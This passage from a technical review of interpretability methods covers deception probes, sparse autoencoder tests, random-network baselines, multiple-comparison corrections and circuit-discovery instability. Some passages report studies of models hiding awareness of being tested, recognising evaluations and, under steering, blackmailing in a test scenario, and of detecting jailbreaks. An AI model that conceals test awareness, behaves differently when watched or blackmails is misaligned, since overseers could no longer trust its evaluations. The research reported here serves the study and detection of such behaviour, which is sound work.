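The "make a bread" test is the first of these experiments, and its result suggests that the malicious-input probes of Wang and colleagues rely on a surface cue. The sycophancy data come close to the second experiment. Each lie and its honest counterpart share the same question and user biography, so wording probably doesn't explain the probe's success within that domain. Probes trained on other kinds of truth also transferred better to sycophancy before the models' chat training (an AUC of 0.74 for Llama-70B) than after it (0.62), which suggests that the training changed how the models represent these lies.

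The third experiment gave weaker results. Ying and colleagues found that moving Llama-8B's activations along the specific directions slightly raised its preference for correct answers to factual questions on average, while moving them along the general direction lowered it. They did not test whether each direction had the most effect in its own domain. In Rift, adding the deception direction produced no plausible lies on eight questions, and subtracting it never restored a truthful answer. One failed intervention does not prove that the probe detected a cue, since a single direction may be too crude to produce a lie.

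Both explanations are still possible for the probes of Natarajan and colleagues. The default probe may respond partly to role-play, because it flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company. But the scores of the 16 deception probes fell into four groups, which is consistent with a model that represents several kinds of deceptive intent. Retraining the probes on data where honest and deceptive answers involve equal amounts of role-play would help to decide between the two explanations.

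## Testing sparse autoencoder features on new data and new concepts

A probe learns whatever best predicts its training labels, even if that is a surface cue. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels, so many researchers hoped that their features would match the concepts a model actually uses and would generalise better to unfamiliar data.

### What the training objective rewards

In the simplest SAEs, the encoder and decoder are:

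z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so each feature is either zero (off) or positive (active). Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a sparsity penalty on either the sum of the features' values or the number of active features (L0). TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the k features with the largest values.

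Neither term in the loss measures whether a feature has a stable meaning. If all the training text is in English, a feature that fires on living rooms in any language has the same value on every training example as one that fires only on the English phrase "living room". The loss is therefore the same for both, and training does not favour the first. The two features differ only on text in other languages. Even there, the loss might not reveal a problem, because another feature with a similar direction could fire in place of the English-only one.

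The sparsity term also doesn't depend on how activity is spread across features. The average L0 is 1 if 100 features each fire on 1% of tokens, and also if one feature fires on every token and the other 99 never fire. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced a known defect to this property: some features fire on a large share of tokens and often make no sense to a reader. An extra penalty on high firing frequencies largely removed these features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

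Claims about SAEs on new data therefore need separate tests:

| Claim | Test on new data | Still unknown after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE reconstructs the activations | Compare ĥ with h | Whether single features mean anything |
| A named feature keeps its meaning | Use the name to predict which texts activate it | Whether the model uses the feature |
| A feature controls behaviour | Change the feature and measure the output | Whether the effect holds in other settings |

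### Reconstruction, names and control

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it on synthetic data built from features they had chosen themselves. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The rate could be different for a real language model, but a good reconstruction clearly doesn't require the right features.

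Some features respond sensibly to unfamiliar data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a repost of 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that features learned only from text also responded to images of the same concepts. A feature for security vulnerabilities fired both on discussions of them and on vulnerable code. The researchers call these observations very preliminary.

The names given to features are often less reliable than the features themselves. A language model usually generates the name from a set of passages, and the name can fit those passages but still be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that had been named "third-person singular verbs". New sentences written to fit that name did not activate the feature, because its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

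The same problem affects scores built from several features. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a small hackathon study, used SAE features in Gemma models to measure how deep a refusal goes. It calibrated and evaluated its score on the same 75 prompts. On held-out prompts with a different framing, the score ranked the categories in the opposite order. Many of the top features responded to general technical or governance vocabulary, so the score may have tracked wording more than refusal.

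*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For a "refusal" feature, that could mean predicting which refusals in chat logs, fiction and emails will activate it, and which similar passages will not.

Whether a feature controls the model's output needs a separate test, because a feature can track a concept without affecting the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary findings that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether a feature is necessary by ablating it, and whether it is sufficient by activating it alone.

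Passing these checks in one setting is limited evidence about others. Joshi and colleagues note that an intervention that induces refusal shows an effect under the tested conditions, but does not show that it would work on new jailbreaks. Ronge and colleagues (2026), whose work is reviewed in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), found that steering Llama 3.1 with SAE features was fragile, because the effect depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* studies SAE methods for stopping a model from leaking personal information, and compares them with random changes that leave the text equally coherent. Without that control, a fall in leaked email addresses could come from almost any disturbance of the activations.

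### Probes built from SAE features

The largest test of whether SAE features help on difficult data comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on subjects ranging from grammar to whether a headline made the front page. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes work as follows:

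1. Run the SAE on the activation at the last token of each training prompt.
2. For each feature, take the difference between its average value on positive and negative examples.
3. Keep the 16 or 128 features with the largest absolute differences.
4. Train a logistic regression on those features alone.

The baselines used the original activations. They were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

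Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether someone who already has the five baselines would gain from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Picking the best SAE probe by its test score would have made SAEs look better than they are. With selection by validation score, adding SAE probes can lower the test AUC. If the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation and 0.88 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86, the SAE probe is chosen and the test AUC falls by 0.02.

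With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the problem harder in ways that they thought would favour a small set of meaningful features:

| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
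| Unbalanced classes | Positives made up 5% to 95% of examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted prompts | Eight datasets with new languages, altered names or harder examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

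They considered two explanations for the failures on shifted prompts. The probes might include irrelevant features that happened to predict the training labels, or the relevant features might fail to transfer. To test the first, they had one language model describe the eight features with the largest differences and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

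The second explanation fits one dataset especially well. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and one feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English data but too broad.

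Across eight SAE designs released from 2023 to 2024, probing performance rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss, which the newer designs had improved, may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks. SAE features were also no better than neurons at isolating known variables on the MIB benchmark.

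### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith and colleagues ran a more detailed version of this test on one safety task, using probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The training set combined harmful and harmless requests with four jailbreaks. It also included harmful-looking prompts with harmless instructions, such as asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions.

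An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new set. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. A probe using about 20 SAE features fitted the training set and was nearly perfect on held-out prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the new set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap to the linear probe.

Part of the gap comes from information that the SAE discards. To measure this, Smith and colleagues trained one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction of them. The table gives the performance lost by using the reconstruction:

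| SAE | Training set | Same kind of prompts | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on the new set as on familiar prompts. A reconstruction can therefore look almost complete on familiar data but lack information that a probe uses on other data.

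The linear probe did far better than the malicious-prompt probes of Wang and colleagues, which caught under half of the attacks in new datasets. One likely reason is that its training data was cleaner and more varied. SAEs helped Smith and colleagues clean the data. A feature for question marks led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting cues before training either kind of probe, so the comparison probably understates how useful the SAE was.

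The result's implications for SAE features are less clear. In a public exchange, Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. The experiment tests the assumption that classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that assumption could be false however good the features are. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that a wide gap still suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues list several possible causes, including that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of the model's concepts. Marks's objection seems right if the question is whether SAE features are real, but for someone who needs a detector, the linear probe is better whatever the cause.

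### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovered the model's own concepts, retraining it with a different random seed should produce mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed that sets the initial weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same pattern in several layers of three language models. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

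Features that appear under only one seed may still be meaningful. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for dogs, while another has separate features for large and small dogs. Both could reconstruct the activations equally well, but a one-to-one comparison would find few matches. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating the features as a useful way to break up the activations, rather than as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

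*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, so comparing what two SAEs do is not enough to establish reproducibility. Similarly, repeated circuit searches can return different edges that work equally well. Someone who reports that a model has a feature for a concept should therefore train SAEs with other seeds and check whether the concept reappears in any form, including as a group of features.

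### Discovering concepts nobody has labelled

The best argument for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody has thought to label, which a supervised probe cannot do. For example, researchers can run an SAE on restaurant reviews and look for features that fire more often in reviews with low ratings. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes work by Movva and colleagues (2025) in which one such feature was for mentions of food safety. In the same work, a feature for mentions of surprise or shock predicted that readers would engage with a news story. The 2026 paper applies the approach to AI-written text and reports that the resulting cues make strong classifiers.

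Discovering features can also lead to predictions about the model itself. Researchers studying why models invent facts found some SAE features that fire on names the model knows something about, and others that fire only on names it doesn't. When they steered the model with these features, it either made up answers where it would normally admit ignorance or declined to answer simple questions, depending on the change.

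*SAE-Audit* (2026) uses predictions about clinical trials to compare SAE features more systematically with neurons and with an untrained random dictionary of the same size, all computed from the same activations. F₁, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measures how well a feature detects a concept that experts annotated. The percentages are for predicting whether a trial would be completed.

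| Measure | SAE features | Neurons | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert concepts detected with F₁ above 0.5 | 58 | 5 | 19 |
| Features whose names passed a standard test | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Features whose names passed a harder test | 25% | 7% | 4% |

This is good evidence that training an SAE adds something in this domain, although three quarters of the SAE's features failed the harder test. The result conflicts with other tests by Korznikov and colleagues, in which random baselines did about as well as trained SAEs.

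Marks describes another use of SAEs that does not depend on surprise. Suppose a classifier predicts professions from short biographies, and gender perfectly predicts profession in the training data. A researcher may know this but have no examples that separate the two. With an SAE, the researcher can look for features that seem to represent gender and remove them. Marks regards this as a fairer test of interpretability than sparse probing because it relies on a person understanding the features. He also acknowledges that deleting gendered words works well on this task, which makes the success less impressive.

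Natural language autoencoders, like SAEs, can start without labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training again rewards reconstruction, so a readable description could still be wrong, and the researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

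A third option is to go back to interpreting neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text is seldom close to the concept. In a harder test, the agents used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

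Once researchers have named a candidate concept, they can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe on them. The results above suggest that the probe will often detect the concept better than the feature that first revealed it.

### Judging methods by useful tasks

Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change how it chooses and evaluates research. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends judging methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for goals the researchers care about on future ones. For example, to test methods for finding hidden aims in a powerful system, one group might train a model with a secret aim and see whether researchers who haven't been told the aim can discover it.

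The team cites its own SAE work as a cautionary example. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. It learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where a simpler method could outperform SAEs.

A proxy task also shows when partial understanding is enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not work better.

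Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team has shifted from fully decomposing models into interpretable parts towards research likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team still does basic research.

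A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and doubts that Newton or Darwin could have done so. The essay allows open-ended work but recommends that researchers set a time limit and then test their insights on a concrete task. According to the essay, Lindsey's team finds such tasks valuable as a final check but less helpful during exploration.

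A method can succeed on a proxy task without serving the goal behind it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss strategic deception. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, several steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but, unlike another direction, did not lead it to blackmail anyone in the test scenario. All of these directions would have looked equally good if the only measure had been whether the model mentioned the test.

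How well SAE probes compare with baselines can depend heavily on the choice of task. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset about the misuse of biology. Their probes used each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat baseline probes on the last token 19.6% of the time. They then added a stronger baseline, which learns how much weight to give each token, and let both kinds of probe use either the last token or all the tokens. With these changes, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of the datasets.

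## Random networks, chance findings and rival explanations

SAE probes looked better against a weak baseline than against a strong one. A system that contains nothing to find is one of the most useful baselines for any interpretability method. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, a standard analysis reported brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions. The analysis tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

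The 2025 paper includes a counterpart from AI. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some principal components of these averaged activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

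### How 600 tests can produce 30 findings

A p-value below 0.05 means that a result at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship. Suppose a researcher tests 50 components in each of 12 layers, which makes 600 tests, and none of the components has anything to do with sentiment. The expected number of false positives is

600 × 0.05 = 30

If 600 tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting no false positives is 0.95⁶⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion. In a real network, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so false positives tend to cluster. The expected number is still 30, but a cluster can look like a signal that persists from layer to layer.

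The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it becomes 0.05/600 = 0.000083, and the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%. The price is that weak but real effects often fail. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which

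p_k ≤ 0.05 × k/600

With 600 tests, the threshold for the 20th smallest p-value is 0.05 × 20/600 ≈ 0.0017. If that p-value is 0.0015 and no larger one meets its own threshold, the researcher accepts 20 findings. This aims to limit the average share of false findings among those accepted to 5%.

The researchers do not expect the correlations in random BERT to survive either correction. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss because it may not be due to chance. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence depends on which words are in it, and words such as "boring" are more common in negative reviews. More data would make this result more statistically significant. Above-chance accuracy therefore shows that the activations carry information about sentiment, but it does not show that the information comes from training.

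### Running the same analysis on a randomised network

A better comparison is with the same method applied to random versions of the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test. If T is the score on the trained network and the researcher also analyses B randomised networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, p = 4/101 = 0.04. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 = 0.048, so even 20 can be enough for a significant result. But this test also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12 = 0.0042, which is possible only with 239 or more randomised networks.

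The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks each. For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations when it read their names. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and randomised the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the activations after the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which suggests that they add to the geographical information in the embeddings.

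The sentiment result leaves open the possibility that BERT has learned something about sentiment. BERT's advantage over the randomised networks grew in the later layers, and averaging over a whole sentence favours information that single words carry. A task that requires more than recognising words, such as detecting negation, would be a better test.

Other controls keep more of the original system and so answer narrower questions:

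| Control | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Did training produce the result? |
| Random layers above trained embeddings | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Did the result appear before the model could do the task? |
| Random rotation of the activations | Do individual neurons matter, or only the space as a whole? |
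| Control task | Could the probe have memorised the answers? |

A control has to match the claim it tests. For example, rotating the activations scrambles individual neurons but does not change how well the best linear probe can do, so it can test a claim about neurons but not one about linear probes. Training checkpoints can show that a measure does not depend on the model's ability. Li and Subramani, for example, found that circuit reuse in OLMo peaked while accuracy on most tasks was still near chance.

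In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always belong to class 7 and "run" to class 3. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In an invented example, a linear probe scores 96% on parts of speech and 70% on the control task, while a larger probe scores 97% and 92%. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points instead of 26, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network. A careful study of a probe needs both control tasks, to test whether the probe is too powerful, and randomised networks, to test whether training mattered.

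### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network control to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model before any training
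- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a trained model that receives a new random vector each time a word occurs, so that no word has a stable representation

For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description from passages that activated the feature. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marks fitted the description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with unstable word vectors scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also similar for trained and randomised models. However, the descriptions fitted less well for randomised versions of small models such as Pythia-70M, and earlier work on a one-layer transformer found a clear gap between trained and random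 weights.

Many features of the random networks respond to a single token, which makes them easy to describe. One feature in an untrained model fired on "trainers" whether the word meant sports shoes, tennis coaches or medical simulators. To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature,

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. H is 0 if one token accounts for everything and 3 if eight tokens contribute equally. In trained models the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not show the same rise. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

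Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. They also point out that a random network performs a simple computation, which the SAE may be describing correctly. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring pipeline explained part of them. That seems compatible with the paper. A score that rewards single-token features will be high wherever words have stable vectors, and a measure such as entropy can distinguish trained networks from random ones.

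Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the directions in the decoder stayed at their random starting values. In another, the same was true of the encoder. In a third, decoder directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or higher. The overall comparison was:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
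|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines still learn a good deal. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can learn when to use each direction. The 0.8 limit also leaves room for learning, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a perpendicular direction favoured by training (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). A similarity of 0.6 is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular. SAE-Audit found a much wider gap on clinical trials, but it compared its SAE with a dictionary that had no training at all, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Korznikov and colleagues' scores are good evidence that the usual measures barely depend on whether feature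 directions are fully trained, but weaker evidence that training them is pointless.

In their synthetic data, the number of true features an SAE recovered also depended on its design. When all true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them and three other designs recovered almost none. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43%, still far more than the others. In that case, nearly all the features that any design recovered were among the most common.

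### Four different problems

Interpretability results can fail for reasons that call for different remedies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates them by treating an explanation e as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain head were ablated. The error of the explanation is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

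where D measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers have to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider (for example, linear probes or circuits) and the measure D.

| Problem | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A finite sample gives the wrong value of L(e) | A new sample of prompts produces a different circuit |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind has a high error | A linear probe for a concept that no single direction captures |
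| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error | Either of two redundant heads accounts for the answer |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The questions are not the ones the claim is about | Probe accuracy as evidence that the model uses sentiment |

Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces only estimation error. A result can also be unstable because more than one explanation fits the data, and it can be hard to tell which problem is present. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different random seeds learned different features. Sampling cannot explain this, because every seed used the same data. It is more likely that several sets of features fit the activations about equally well.

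### Why circuit searches give varying results

Circuit discovery is unstable in several ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) analysed EAP-IG, a circuit discovery method. According to Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), who build on that analysis in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, EAP-IG found significantly different circuits on new prompts from the same distribution, and sometimes drastically different ones on paraphrased prompts.

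Wu and colleagues trace part of the first effect to how EAP-IG calculates its scores. It gives equal weight to the gradients at each of K steps from the counterfactual to the clean prompt, although an activation need not change by the same amount at each step. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), weights each gradient by the actual change. With a_k for the activation and g_k for the gradient at step k, the two scores are

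EAP-IG = (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + … + g_{K−1})/K

CEAP = g_0(a_1 − a_0) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

An activation might rise from 0 to 0.2 in the first step, where the gradient is 3, and from 0.2 to 2 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The first step raises the output by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the second adds nothing, so CEAP gives 0.6. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gives 2 × (3 + 0)/2 = 3, five times the actual effect. Wu and colleagues prove that, when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their effect, and that EAP-IG may not.

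The stability test compared circuits found using four sets of 1,000 prompts, all drawn from the same larger dataset. Across four models and three tasks, the CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, with similar faithfulness. Since the two methods sometimes overlapped equally, a better scoring rule removes only some of the variation.

Rephrasing a task can also change which circuit is found. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A larger sample cannot remove this difference. They conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

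That conclusion goes further than the overlap figures support. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with few edges in common can still perform each other's function, so a comparison of edges needs a transfer test as well. Wu and colleagues do report one failure, in which they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage a plural verb, but the model favoured a singular one. This single case shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. Wu and colleagues also tested whether training a model with fewer non-zero weights would merge the circuits. Overlap between templates increased, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks, so the shared edges may not belong to a single algorithm for the task.

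A third kind of variation comes from the score. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q_circuit/Q_model|

where Q is how much the output changes between the counterfactual and the clean prompt. If Q is 0.8 for the model and 0.6 for the circuit, U is 0.25. If Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, U is 20, although the circuit is off by 0.2 both times. Extreme scores in their experiments usually came from prompts on which the model's own response was close to zero. On one prompt, U was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 when the circuit grew. Scores for single prompts are therefore a poor way to decide where a circuit works.

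Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace a single score with formal tests of three properties. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in the circuit, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits they tested, those that researchers had built into a network had all three properties, while those discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees. Such tests help reject a poor circuit, but two different circuits may both pass.

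### Eighty-five perfect circuits for one function

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can pass. They used networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in more than one way:

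(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas always give the same final answer but reach it through different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, the steps "A or B" and "A and B" are both 1, while both steps of the other formula are 0. The formulas are therefore rival accounts of what happens inside the network.

The researchers first searched for circuits and then interpreted them. They tried removing every possible combination of neurons and connections, which left 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their steps under interchange interventions, the test that MIB uses for causal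 variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. But training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger and trained on far more tasks, so these results do not show whether it would have more rival explanations or fewer.

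The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these, combined with the intact earlier layers, forms a valid circuit for the whole network.

The counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Many of the circuits presumably differ by a neuron or connection that has little effect, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But some of the disagreement is real, because both XOR algorithms passed every test. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

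Additional interventions can sometimes settle the matter. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input X to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Now suppose a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0:

| Explanation | Predicted output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 |
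|---|---|
| A alone | 1 |
| B alone | 0 |
| A and B | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 |

This rules out the circuit with only B. Setting B to 1 in the same way rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. It is obvious which interventions to try in this network, but finding them in a large model with backup pathways is an unsolved problem.

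### What a probe, an SAE and an ablation support

Joshi and colleagues recommend starting with the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the research question. They sort estimands using the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped found modern causal inference. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. For refusal, the levels are:

| Level | Question | What a positive result leaves open |
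|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them alter the refusal rate? | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Would this change have made the model refuse this particular jailbreak? | Whether it would work on other prompts |

A probe supports a claim of association. Its estimand is how well someone can decode refusal from the activations. An SAE also yields association only, even when a good description lets someone predict when a feature will be active. An ablation reaches the level of intervention, but for a particular replacement value and set of prompts. If do(h = h′) means setting the activations to h′, the estimand is

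P(refusal | do(h = h′)) − P(refusal)

Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful prompts before an intervention and 60 after it, an effect of 40 percentage points. This would happen if the model refused 40 more prompts and still refused the original 20, but also if it now complied with those 20 and refused 60 of the other 80. A safety team therefore cannot tell from the average whether the intervention would have stopped a given attack.

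Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for changes to specific activations, because researchers can rerun the network on the same prompt with only those activations changed. Questions about concepts are harder, such as what the model would have done had it recognised the request as harmful. Researchers must then know which change in the activations corresponds to recognising harm and nothing else.

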